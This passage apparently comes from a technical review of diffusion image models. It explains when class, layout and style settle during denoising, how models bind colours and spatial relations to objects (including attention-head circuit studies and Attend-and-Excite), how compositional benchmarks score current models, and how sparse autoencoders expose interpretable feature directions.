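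Real classes are not mirror images of each other. Causin and Marta show that, without exact symmetry, a new peak normally appears beside an existing one, rather than the existing peak splitting in two. They confirmed this on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and got a symmetric split only after making the data symmetric.

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) extended the theory to many classes in nested groups. Suppose someone adds noise to pictures of brown cats and then removes it. With too little noise, the results are still brown cats, and with too much they can be anything. There may be a critical window in between, a range of noise levels at which the results are cats of every colour. It begins where noise has made brown cats indistinguishable from other cats, and ends where it starts to mix cats with other things.

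The window's start and end times depend mainly on the logarithms of distances between groups, because the strength of the image shrinks exponentially as noise is added. If the centres of the cat groups are at most 10 units apart and the nearest other group is 40 units away, the window lasts about ln(40/10), or 1.4 units of time, ignoring smaller terms. Generation passes through such windows in reverse, so a sample first becomes a cat and later a brown one. Li and Chen's proof assumes a perfect denoiser and data made up of single-peaked groups.

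### Noising a finished picture and denoising it again

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran this experiment in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, using photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They added noise to the photographs up to a chosen level out of 1,000, then had a diffusion model remove it without a prompt or class label.

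With little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. At around noise level 500, the class suddenly changed too, but some details survived. One leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots, and one car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

To measure this, the team passed 10,000 original pictures and their new versions through an image classifier and compared the activations layer by layer. In the late layers, which respond to whole objects, similarity dropped sharply at the point where the class changed. In the early layers, which respond to local features, similarity changed smoothly, and beyond the transition it was higher than in the other layers. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) repeated the experiment with CLIP embeddings and found the transition somewhat later, at 60–70% of the way to full noise.

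These results complicate the coarse-to-fine account. Ho and colleagues had observed that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, but Sclocchi and colleagues found that small-scale features can survive noise that changes the class. They explain this with a tree-structured model of data, in which a class consists of parts, such as a head and paws, and each part consists of smaller features, such as eyes and ears. Every part can appear in several versions.

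Noise makes the smallest features uncertain. An ideal denoiser infers the parts from these features, and the class from the parts. Below a critical noise level, the evidence gets stronger with each step up the tree, and above it, weaker. In a deep tree, a small increase in noise can therefore take the class from nearly certain to nearly unknown, while single features become uncertain only gradually. Simple mixtures of separate groups also produce a sudden change of class, but they don't explain how features of one class can end up in another, such as a leopard's spots on a butterfly.

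### Changing or removing the prompt partway

Researchers can also test how long the prompt keeps affecting the picture as a text-to-image model generates it. Yi and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 captions, leaving out the prompt for the last part of the process. They compared the CLIP embedding of each picture with that of the picture made using the prompt throughout (a similarity of 1 means the embeddings are identical). They used two samplers, DDIM with 50 steps and DPM-Solver with 25.

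| Model and sampler | Last 20% without prompt | Last 40% | Last 60% | Last 80% | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.838 | 0.539 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DDIM | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.902 | 0.550 |
| PixArt-α, DDIM | 0.999 | 0.935 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.522 |
| PixArt-α, DPM-Solver | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.648 | 0.625 |

In the two Stable Diffusion models, the first 40% of the steps were enough to put nearly all of the prompt's content into the picture. PixArt-α needed the prompt for longer. CLIP similarity mostly reflects a picture's general content, so these scores don't rule out changes in fine texture.

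In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025), Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues added a concept to the prompt partway through generation. For example, they began with "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then judged whether the person in the finished picture was old. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on five models, with 100 different starting noises for each. Their main measure was the latest point at which an addition still succeeded half the time.

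Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added earliest. Age and gender came in the middle, and accessories such as glasses could be added latest. The halfway point for accessories came after 54% of the process in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 59% in SDXL and 47% in Stable Diffusion 3.5. For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, it came after 31%.

Part of this order may reflect how much of the picture has to change. Glasses affect a small area, while turning summer into winter affects almost everything. The setting also mattered. In SDXL, a baby could be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, and medical scrubs later in a hospital than on a street. Removing a concept by switching back to the plain prompt tended to stop working earlier than adding one. A concept therefore has no single settling time, because the timing depends on what the researcher tries to change it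 into.

Two earlier studies looked at layout and objects more directly. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) divided generation into four stages and varied a U-Net model's prompt between them. Changing "standing" to "sitting" after the first stage had no effect on an animal's posture. When the prompt had "cat" in the middle two stages and "cow" in the other two, the model drew a cat. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) divided generation into three intervals and changed only the values in cross-attention, not the keys. In an example with two balls on a street, changing the word in the second interval produced pyramids or mugs in the same layout, and changing it in the third altered the objects' surface texture. Both studies illustrate the order with example pictures, so they are weaker evidence for exact timings than the larger experiments.

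These texture results are compatible with Sammani and colleagues' finding that style emerges early. The styles they studied, such as "sketch" and "painting", affect the whole picture, whereas the texture of a mug is a local detail.

Layout also becomes visible early in newer models. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) took the denoiser's prediction of the clean picture at every step and measured how well it matched the prompt. The match rose steeply and then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then the predictions showed the main layout, though it may still be possible to change the layout after it appears.

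### How the schedule, sampler and guidance affect the order

Percentages of steps are hard to compare between models, because noise schedules pass through the same noise levels at different rates. In the example with cats and dogs, the classes separate at s = 1. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, s falls to 1 at about level 260, after 74% of evenly spaced steps. Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, which mixes image and noise as (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε. Here s equals t/(1 − t), so it falls to 1 at t = 0.5, after half of the steps if t falls evenly.

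Sammani and colleagues found that concepts settled earlier and more abruptly in the rectified-flow models (Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev) than in the other three models. But they measured time in steps, and the models also differ in architecture and training data, so rectified flow may not be the cause.

The sampler also matters. In the two-class example, the distribution of noisy values splits at a noise variance s² of 1, whatever the sampler. Samples can start to move away from the middle before the noise falls to that level, because samplers also rescale the image. For one choice of noising process, Causin and Marta's formulas put this point at a variance of 2 for a sampler that adds no fresh noise and about 1.24 for one that does. In the PixArt-α results, similarity without the prompt for the last 60% of the process was 0.744 with DDIM and 0.911 with DPM-Solver. The number of steps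 also differed, so the sampler may not account for the whole gap.

Guidance affects objects most while they are still unsettled. In *Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift*, Yi and Wang (2026) applied guidance to SDXL for only five steps, at either the start or the end of a middle range of noise levels. An object detector found 68.2% of the requested kinds of object when guidance came at the start, and 43.9% when it came at the end.

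Other kinds of image generator can settle these properties in a different order. *ATLAS* (2026) switched prompts partway through generation in an autoregressive model that builds a picture at increasing resolutions. Colour and texture mostly followed the old prompt if the switch came after three resolutions were complete, while the kind of object could still change until the fifth. The test used only ten pairs of prompts per property, but it suggests that working from coarse to fine doesn't always fix objects before textures.

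### Few-step and one-step models

With fewer steps, each step covers a wider range of noise levels, and several features may settle in the same step. Many of the usual steps add little. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) tested add-on networks that make a model imitate the style or object in a reference picture. In SDXL, similarity to the reference style was 0.732 with 5 steps, 0.800 with 20 and 0.806 with 50. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity to the reference object was 0.218 with 5 steps, 0.455 with 20 and 0.473 with 50. In both cases, going from 20 to 50 steps brought little improvement. These figures can't show whether style settles before objects, because the measures and models differ.

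If the noisiest levels settle almost nothing, a sampler with few steps should not waste any on them. Raya and Ambrogioni started generation at a less noisy level, from random noise adjusted to match the statistics of training images noised to that level. With five DDIM steps on CIFAR-10, this improved the FID from 44.61 to 26.36.

A one-step model goes from noise to a finished picture in a single pass. Developers usually make one by distillation, training a fast model on the behaviour of a slower one. *From Structure to Detail* (2025) turned a 50-step version of SANA into a one-step model and reports that imitating the slow model's path preserves the overall structure but loses fine detail. It therefore adds a second round of training to restore the detail. In this case structure comes before detail during training, since generation has only one step.

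*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) turned a diffusion model into a one-step generator while keeping 85% of its parameters unchanged. The new training used only 200,000 images and rewarded pictures that a second network could not tell from real ones. Most of what the model had learned for gradual denoising therefore also worked in a single pass. A one-step generator has no sequence of steps in which layout could settle before texture, so any remaining order would have to arise across the network's layers.

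## How does the model give each object its own colour and place?

The prompt "a red cube on top of a blue ball" names two objects, two colours and a relation. To follow it, a model must give each colour to the right object, which researchers call attribute binding, and put the cube above the ball. When image models get this wrong, they typically leave out an object, swap the colours or reverse the relation, for example by drawing an astronaut on a horse when the prompt was "a horse riding an astronaut".

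Much of the early evidence concerns DALL·E 2. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately difficult prompts and got ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but no prompt produced ten correct ones. When a prompt named only two or three objects, nearly all the pictures contained them. A requested colour usually appeared somewhere, but not always on the right object.

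Relations between objects were harder for DALL·E 2 to draw. For *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) used it to generate 1,350 pictures from 75 simple prompts, covering 15 relations such as "in", "under", "pushing" and "helping". They asked 169 people to pick out the pictures that matched their prompts, and on average people picked only 22%. Familiar scenes matched far more often than odd ones, with 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that even its correct pictures probably reflected common arrangements in the training images more than any general rule for "in" or "on".

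The astronaut example comes from Google's Imagen, which drew astronauts on horses well. Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut* shows four failed attempts at a horse riding an astronaut, and four more from another model. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that DALL·E 3 was much better at relations than DALL·E 2, but that its accuracy still fell when a prompt swapped subject and object or combined two relations.

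### Why a bag of words is not enough

"Red cube, blue ball" and "blue cube, red ball" contain the same four words. Suppose a model represents a prompt by adding up one fixed vector per word. The order of addition makes no difference, so both prompts get the same vector:

red + cube + blue + ball = blue + cube + red + ball

Researchers call a text representation a bag of words if it records which words a prompt contains but not their order. With such a representation, the model can't distinguish "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". It draws the same picture for both prompts from the same starting noise, and that picture can match at most one of them.

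The model needs the prompt's word order to match each colour and place to the right object. Cross-attention takes a weighted average over the tokens that doesn't depend on their order, so the text encoder has to put the order into the token vectors, either by marking each vector with its position or by letting neighbouring words change one another's vectors.

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained a model whose text vectors contained no information about word order. It drew the right shapes in 86% of pictures, gave them the right colours in 42%, and also got the spatial relation right in 21%. A model that drew the right shapes as often but guessed their colours and positions would do about as well, since it would pair colours with shapes correctly half the time and place the objects correctly in half of those pictures.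 When the researchers added a position code to each word's vector, the figure for colours rose to 86% and the figure for relations to 84%.

### A model trained on two shapes

That test was part of a larger study of how a diffusion transformer places objects. Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 10,000 pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. Each picture showed two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue, on a grey background. The caption gave their relation, as in "red triangle is above blue circle", but left out each colour word half of the time. The relation was one of eight directions (the four sides and the four diagonals), or "in front of" or "behind" if the shapes overlapped.

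The models follow PixArt's design, with separate cross-attention layers, and divide the latent into 8 × 8 patches. The largest has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A program scores each finished picture by finding the shapes and checking their colours and positions, so the scores don't depend on human raters or another neural network.

The researchers compared several text encoders, including T5 and one that gave every token a fixed random vector plus a position code. In the random encoder, unlike in T5, the vector for "square" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, so the denoiser has to work out the relation itself.

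With either encoder, the models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belongs to which shape, and last of all the relation. The models with T5 learned faster, and the stages followed one another more closely. (This is the order of learning during training, not the order in which a finished model settles a picture.)

### Two attention heads that divide the work

In the largest model with random word vectors, two cross-attention heads largely determined where each object went. One, in layer 2, connects relation words such as "above" to the region where the first-named object should go. It is active from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise. The other, in layer 4, connects each shape word to the patches where that shape is forming. It is active mainly from step 4 to step 8 of 14.

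Wang and colleagues ablated the heads one at a time. Blocking the relation head's access to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads' access had a negligible effect. The scoring was lenient and counted "above and to the right" as "above", so some of the remaining 33% may be due to chance. Blocking the shape head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The smaller drop suggests that other parts of the network can partly replace this head.

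Another experiment tested whether the shape head uses the relation head's output. The researchers gave the shape head artificial patches that contained only position codes and the relation head's output. Patches in the marked region then gave "square" a high weight. Without the relation head's output, the pattern was weak.

The three larger sizes of the model had the same kind of relation head. The smallest had none and got only about 5% of relations right.

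### How "above" becomes a vertical gradient

The relation head can find the top of the canvas before there is any picture because every patch carries a position code. Let pₛ be the code of patch s, v the vector for "above", and W_Q and W_K the head's query and key matrices. Leaving out the constant √d, the attention score is

score(s) = (pₛ W_Q) · (v W_K)

For a given word, everything except pₛ is fixed, so v and the two matrices combine into a single vector a:

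score(s) = pₛ · a

The position code is a list of sines and cosines of the patch's row and column numbers. Suppose one entry is sin(0.2y), where y is the row, from 0 at the top to 7 at the bottom. Suppose also that training has given a the value −2 at this entry and 0 everywhere else. Then

score(s) = −2 · sin(0.2y)

The score is 0 in the top row, −1.13 in row 3 and −1.97 in the bottom row. The formula doesn't include the column, so all patches in a row get the same score, and the scores form a vertical gradient.

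Suppose the exponentials of all the other words' scores add up to 3 at every patch. The softmax then gives "above" a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, in the top row, 0.10 in row 3, and 0.04 in the bottom row. Patches in the top row therefore receive about six times as much of the word's value as patches in the bottom row, and the shape head later uses this difference.

In the real head, *a* has hundreds of entries, but the maps that Wang and colleagues calculated from its weights also form smooth gradients. The map for "above" is highest at the top, and the map for "below and to the right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

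To search for such heads, the researchers compared each map with an ideal ramp:

T(x, y) = dₓ · x + d_y · y

Here x and y run from −1 to 1, with y increasing downwards, and (dₓ, d_y) is (0, −1) for "above" and (1, 0) for "right". They subtracted the average from both the map and the ramp, then calculated the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The method needs no generated pictures, so it can check every head quickly. But it assumes that position codes dominate the queries, and only ablation can establish whether a head whose map matches the ramp well affects the picture.

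### With T5, one word holds the relation

The models with T5 did about equally well on captions like those in training, but they worked differently. Hiding the relation word ("above" in "red square above blue circle") from the denoiser had little effect, but hiding the second shape word ("circle") lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for the second shape word, and the denoiser got both the object and its place from that vector.

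Wang and colleagues confirmed this by changing the vector. They estimated what each relation adds to it on average. Then, in the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" part from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. One head in layer 3 turns the relation part of the vector into a gradient over the canvas, much as the relation head does in the other model.

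Adding the filler word "the" before the second object made this mechanism fail. The table gives the share of pictures with the correct relation, with and without the added word.

| Text encoder | "… is above blue circle" | "… is above the blue circle" |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position code | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

With T5, the extra "the" left the colours on the right shapes, but the first object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second. Over a balanced set of relations, that average should be close to zero. The extra word had shifted the vector for the second shape, and the denoiser responded as it would to a change of relation. Reversing the sentence or using a synonym for a colour also sharply lowered relation accuracy.

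Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that the text encoder may be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real models too. Their results with CLIP complicate that conclusion, because the CLIP model also got the relation mainly from the second shape word, yet the extra "the" did not hurt its performance. Relying on one word is therefore not enough to make a model fragile. The training captions also never had "the" before a shape, whereas it is very common in ordinary captions.

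The study's findings may also not carry over to larger models. It used only three shapes and two colours, and every direction corresponds to a simple gradient. Relations such as "riding" and "helping" do not, so a model must draw them in some other way. In FLUX, which uses joint attention, the text vectors also change from layer to layer, so information about a relation can move from one word's vector to another's inside the denoiser.

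In the one test on a large pretrained model, PixArt-Sigma handled only 8 of 30 pairs of objects with more than trivial accuracy. For "A dog is on the left of a human", hiding one word at a time suggested that the relation word carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some, whereas the relation word had hardly mattered in the small T5 models. Based on the weights, three heads were likely relation heads, but this is weaker evidence than the ablations in the small models.

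### Does the fault lie in the text encoding or in the attention?

Researchers have two main explanations for missing objects and swapped colours. One is that the text encoder gives the denoiser a poor description of which words belong together. The other is that the description is good enough, but the denoiser's attention gives too little weight to part of it.

Most evidence for the first explanation concerns CLIP. In "a green bench and a red car", the token "car" should take in information mainly from "red". *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (2024) found that in CLIP's last layer "car" also takes in a good deal from "green", and that this kind of error happens less often in T5. *Magnet* (2024) suggests that the problem is partly due to CLIP's training, which matches images to a single end-of-text vector and never directly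 trains the vectors of individual words.

These results show that the encoding is flawed, but not that the flaw causes errors in the picture. Hong, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TIE* by changing the encoding. CLIP's vectors all lean towards a common average direction. Words later in a prompt tend to lean further, and later objects and colours go missing from the picture more often. When the researchers rotated the vectors of objects and colours towards the common direction, the share of requested items missing from the picture rose from 27.3% to 35.7%. Rotating them away from it lowered the share to 22.3%, and rotations of the same size in random directions made almost no difference.

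Hong and colleagues also hid the colour word from the other words in a single layer of the encoder. Hiding it in the first layer raised the loss rate by 58.5 percentage points, but hiding it in a middle layer raised the rate by only 1 point. This fits Basu and colleagues' earlier finding that the first self-attention layer of CLIP has a special role in Stable Diffusion.

CLIP's text embedding records which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP often fails to tell apart captions with swapped colours when it matches them to images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports both findings and shows that a simple linear transformation of the text embedding improves the matching. So the information can be present in a form that the next stage doesn't use.

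### Attend-and-Excite

*Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) addressed the second explanation. The researchers noticed that nothing in Stable Diffusion ensures that every object in the prompt gets a high attention weight somewhere in the picture. For a prompt with a cat and a frog, the model might draw only the cat, while the attention map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant areas.

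Their method corrects this during generation, without any new training. At a denoising step, it averages the cross-attention maps of the 16 × 16 layers and finds the highest weight that each object word has on any patch. The loss for a word s is

loss(s) = 1 − highest weight of s

The method then acts on the word with the largest loss. If "cat" reaches 0.7 and "frog" only 0.2, the losses are 0.3 and 0.8, so the frog needs help. With L as the larger loss and α as a step size, the method changes the latent z to

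z′ = z − α · ∇L

The method moves the latent in the direction that raises the highest weight for "frog". It blurs the maps beforehand so that a single stray patch can't satisfy the condition. It makes these updates only during the first 25 of 50 steps, because later steps no longer move objects. At three of these steps it repeats the update until every object word reaches a minimum weight, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. The minimum rises in stages because too many updates at once would produce incoherent pictures.

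In a survey, 65 people compared sets of pictures made by Stable Diffusion, Attend-and-Excite and two other methods, and chose the set that best fitted each prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes on prompts for two animals, 78% on those for an animal with an object, and 77% on those for two coloured objects.

The method leaves the text encoding unchanged, so the encoding must already have contained enough information to draw the missing object. This supports the second explanation for neglected objects. It doesn't prove that low attention was the original cause, since the update changes the whole latent and may help in other ways. Colours also improved, although the loss has no term for them. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which adds information from "blue" to the encoding of "cat" in "a blue cat". If so, strengthening attention to an object corrects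 its colour only to the extent that the encoder has linked the two words. The researchers list relations such as "riding on" and "beneath" as unsolved.

The experiments suggest that both explanations are partly right. Hong and colleagues changed only the text vectors, Chefer and colleagues changed only the latent, and each change affected how often objects went missing.

### What current models still get wrong

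GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts such as "a red apple and a green cup". An object detector finds the objects in each picture, and CLIP classifies their colours. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) lists results for SANA, a small diffusion transformer, and Qwen-Image, a much larger model from 2025.

| Category | SANA | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.77 | 0.92 |
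| Counting | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Colour of one object | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Position | 0.21 | 0.76 |

Models have improved greatly at positioning objects and at giving two objects the right colours, but these remain the weakest categories. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in GenEval's scoring. For example, it tends to mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the outlines of the two objects overlap. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge the pictures instead. People judged 93.1% of the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct, compared with 75.4% for GenEval. The figure from people rose to 96.7% when a language model first added detail to the prompts. Simple prompts with two objects are therefore mostly solved.

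Longer prompts are still difficult. Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 new prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, counts and relations). The best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right, but it got every element right in only 35.8% of the prompts. Across models, objects were easy, while counts, positions and verbs such as "chasing" were hard. The contrast was even clearer for Qwen-Image alone, which drew the right objects 99% of the time and put them in the right positions 60% of the time.

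*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of such failures by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, argues that demands like counting and placing interfere with one another when a prompt combines them. The results for Qwen-Image can be explained with little interference. If each element has an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with 3 elements succeeds 62% of the time and one with 10 elements 20%. The average over all lengths from 3 to 10 is 38%, close to the 35.8% that Kamath and colleagues measured.

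*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is the hardest recent test. Its 801 prompts have strict conditions, such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun or 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, meeting every condition in 23.9% of all tasks but only 11.2% of those about space and perspective. FLUX.2 dev, an open model, scored 3.5% overall. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture instead of using an image model, scored 40.5% overall and 26.7% on the spatial tasks, though its pictures were less attractive.

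Hu and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, and this raised its overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve calculation or written text. On spatial tasks the score fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so more explicit descriptions did not help the model put things in the right place.

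## What can be learned from feature directions inside the network?

The activation for one image patch can be a list of 1,280 numbers. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, but certain directions in activation space do. If one direction corresponds to tiger stripes, an activation that extends far in that direction means the model is representing stripes at that patch. Feature directions can also reveal things nobody thought to look for, whereas an attention heat map can only locate something a researcher names. Researchers can add or remove a feature during generation and see how the picture changes.

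### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in an activation belongs to one neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron.

A space of 1,280 dimensions can hold only 1,280 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that d dimensions can hold at least exp(dε²/8) vectors of length 1 whose dot products with one another are at most ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million. Such directions interfere slightly with one another, but this does little harm as long as only a few are active at once.

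A tiny model with two neurons and four features shows the problem:

fur = (0.8, 0.6),  stripes = (−0.6, 0.8),  snow = (1, 0),  grass = (0.96, 0.28)

Suppose that a patch of tiger contains 5 units of fur and 10 of stripes. Its activation is 5 · (0.8, 0.6) + 10 · (−0.6, 0.8), or (−2, 11). The fur raises the first neuron by 4 and the stripes lower it by 6, so its value is −2. A researcher can't work out how much fur there is from either neuron alone.

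### How a sparse autoencoder separates the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few feature directions. Its encoder calculates how much of each feature is present, and its decoder adds the features up again:

s = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))  and  h′ = W_dec · s + b

Here h is the activation, b is a learned offset, and s holds one coefficient per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, and TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to 0. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a feature direction. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to reduce the reconstruction error:

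loss = ‖h − h′‖²

Older SAEs push most coefficients towards 0 by adding a penalty λ · (s₁ + s₂ + …) to the loss instead of using TopK.

In the tiger example, let b be 0 and let the encoder take the dot product of h with each feature direction. The results are 5 for fur, 10 for stripes, −2 for snow and 1.16 for grass. ReLU removes snow, and TopK with k = 2 removes grass. The decoder returns 5 · fur + 10 · stripes = (−2, 11), with no error. With k = 1, only stripes would remain, the decoder would return (−6, 8), and the loss would be 4² + 3² = 25.

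The result with k = 2 is exact because the fur and stripes directions are at right angles. Real SAEs have thousands of overlapping directions, so some error always remains. They also tend to develop dead features, which are never active, and many training methods add a second loss term to reactivate them.

### Earlier work: h-space

Researchers were editing pictures with directions in activation space before they applied SAEs to diffusion models. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, used the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the image is smallest, and called its activations h-space. In a model that draws 256 × 256 pixel faces, the bottleneck is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position, according to *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023). To edit a face, researchers add an offset to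 these numbers while the model generates the image.

Kwon and colleagues reported that the same offset has a similar effect on different pictures and at different steps, and that a larger offset has a larger effect. Each of their models generated one kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. They also had to search for a separate direction for each attribute they wanted to change, whereas an SAE finds thousands of directions at once without a list of attributes.

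### From recorded activations to changed pictures

Most studies of SAEs in image models follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a layer and a denoising step, generate many pictures, and record the activations.
2. Train an SAE on the recordings. The image model itself does not change.
3. For each feature, look at the pictures and patches where it is most active, and give it a label.
4. Generate a picture again from the same prompt and noise, adding the feature direction to the activations of some patches or subtracting it, and compare the result with the original.

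The third step shows only that a feature occurs together with something in the picture, so the fourth tests whether the feature has an effect. In the tiger example, subtracting 10 units of stripes from (−2, 11) leaves (4, 3), which is plain fur.

Classifier-free guidance complicates the fourth step, because the denoiser runs both with and without the prompt. Suppose that adding a feature to either run shifts that run's noise prediction by δ. If a researcher adds the feature to both runs, the shift cancels in the difference between them, and the guided prediction moves by only δ. Adding the feature only to the run with the prompt moves the guided prediction by w · δ, where w is the guidance scale. Subtracting it from the other run as well increases the shift to (2w − 1) · δ. With w = 7.5, the three shifts are 1, 7.5 and 14 times δ. Surkov and colleagues saw this in SDXL, where a tiger-texture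 feature had no visible effect when they added it to both runs, even at double strength, and worked best when they added it to one run and subtracted it from the other.

### Different blocks do different work

Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks with cross-attention. They switched off each block in turn and chose the four that affected the picture most. For each of these, they recorded what the block adds to every patch in pictures from 1.5 million prompts. This gave 384 million activations per block, on which they trained SAEs with 5,120 features.

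One test of whether the features are more specific than neurons compared pictures in which a given feature was strongly active, measuring their similarity to one another in CLIP's embedding space. Random pictures scored 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt scored 0.89.

| Block | Apparent role | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
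| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The blocks' roles were inferred partly from looking at examples. Switching off down.2.1 changed the sizes, positions and framing of everything, while switching off up.0.1 removed most of the colour and texture. In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, subtracting one feature of down.2.1 removed the strings of lights in the background, and subtracting another removed the tents. These blocks run in sequence within a single denoising step, so a one-step model seems to go from composition to texture across its layers, much as multi-step models do across their steps.

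In a larger test, Surkov and colleagues measured how well features can transfer a property from one picture to another. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig instead of a bunny. They then generated the bunny again, subtracting the features most typical of the bunny and adding those most typical of the pig. They did this for 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. A good edit makes the picture fit the pig prompt better and changes little else. Most of the features selected for edits to colour, material, background and style came from up.0.1, while the other kinds of edit used mostly features from up.0.0. Few of the selected features came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect on composition. This may be because the paired pictures share their noise and most of their prompt, and so differ little in composition.

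### Do features steer better than simpler methods?

In the same test, SAE features did better than neurons in eight of the nine kinds of edit. They also did better than a simple method that transfers the entire difference between the two pictures' activations. The exception was deleting an object, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. But the simple method was also highly effective, and the more features the researchers transferred, the more closely the SAE edits resembled its results. The main advantage of an SAE is therefore that it lets researchers transfer only part of the difference.

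Results from language models are less favourable. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steer them better than SAEs do. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a common method of light retraining. So at least part of the problem was choosing the right feature.

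Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, starts from a named object and looks for the smallest set of features in SDXL Turbo that can distinguish patches inside the object from patches outside it at least 95% as accurately as the full set. Baker then tests the selected features both by adding the object to pictures and by removing it. The two tests can give different results. Adding a feature may be enough to draw a horse, but subtracting it may not remove one, because later blocks and the prompt can restore the horse.

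### Who decides what a feature means?

An SAE produces numbered directions without names, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o label the features of down.2.1 from example pictures. Some labels were concrete, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", and others vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". To check the labels, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 prompts closest in meaning to each one. On average, the labelled feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% in a random baseline. The labels are therefore informative, but a feature is often inactive where its label suggests it should be active.

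A language model can find a common phrase for almost any group of pictures, so Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, instead used image-recognition programs to name and outline the objects in pictures from 40,000 prompts. They gave a feature an object's name only if the feature's active area and the object's outline overlapped by more than half, on the measure that Tang and colleagues used for heat maps. This method is stricter, but object names describe lighting and texture poorly.

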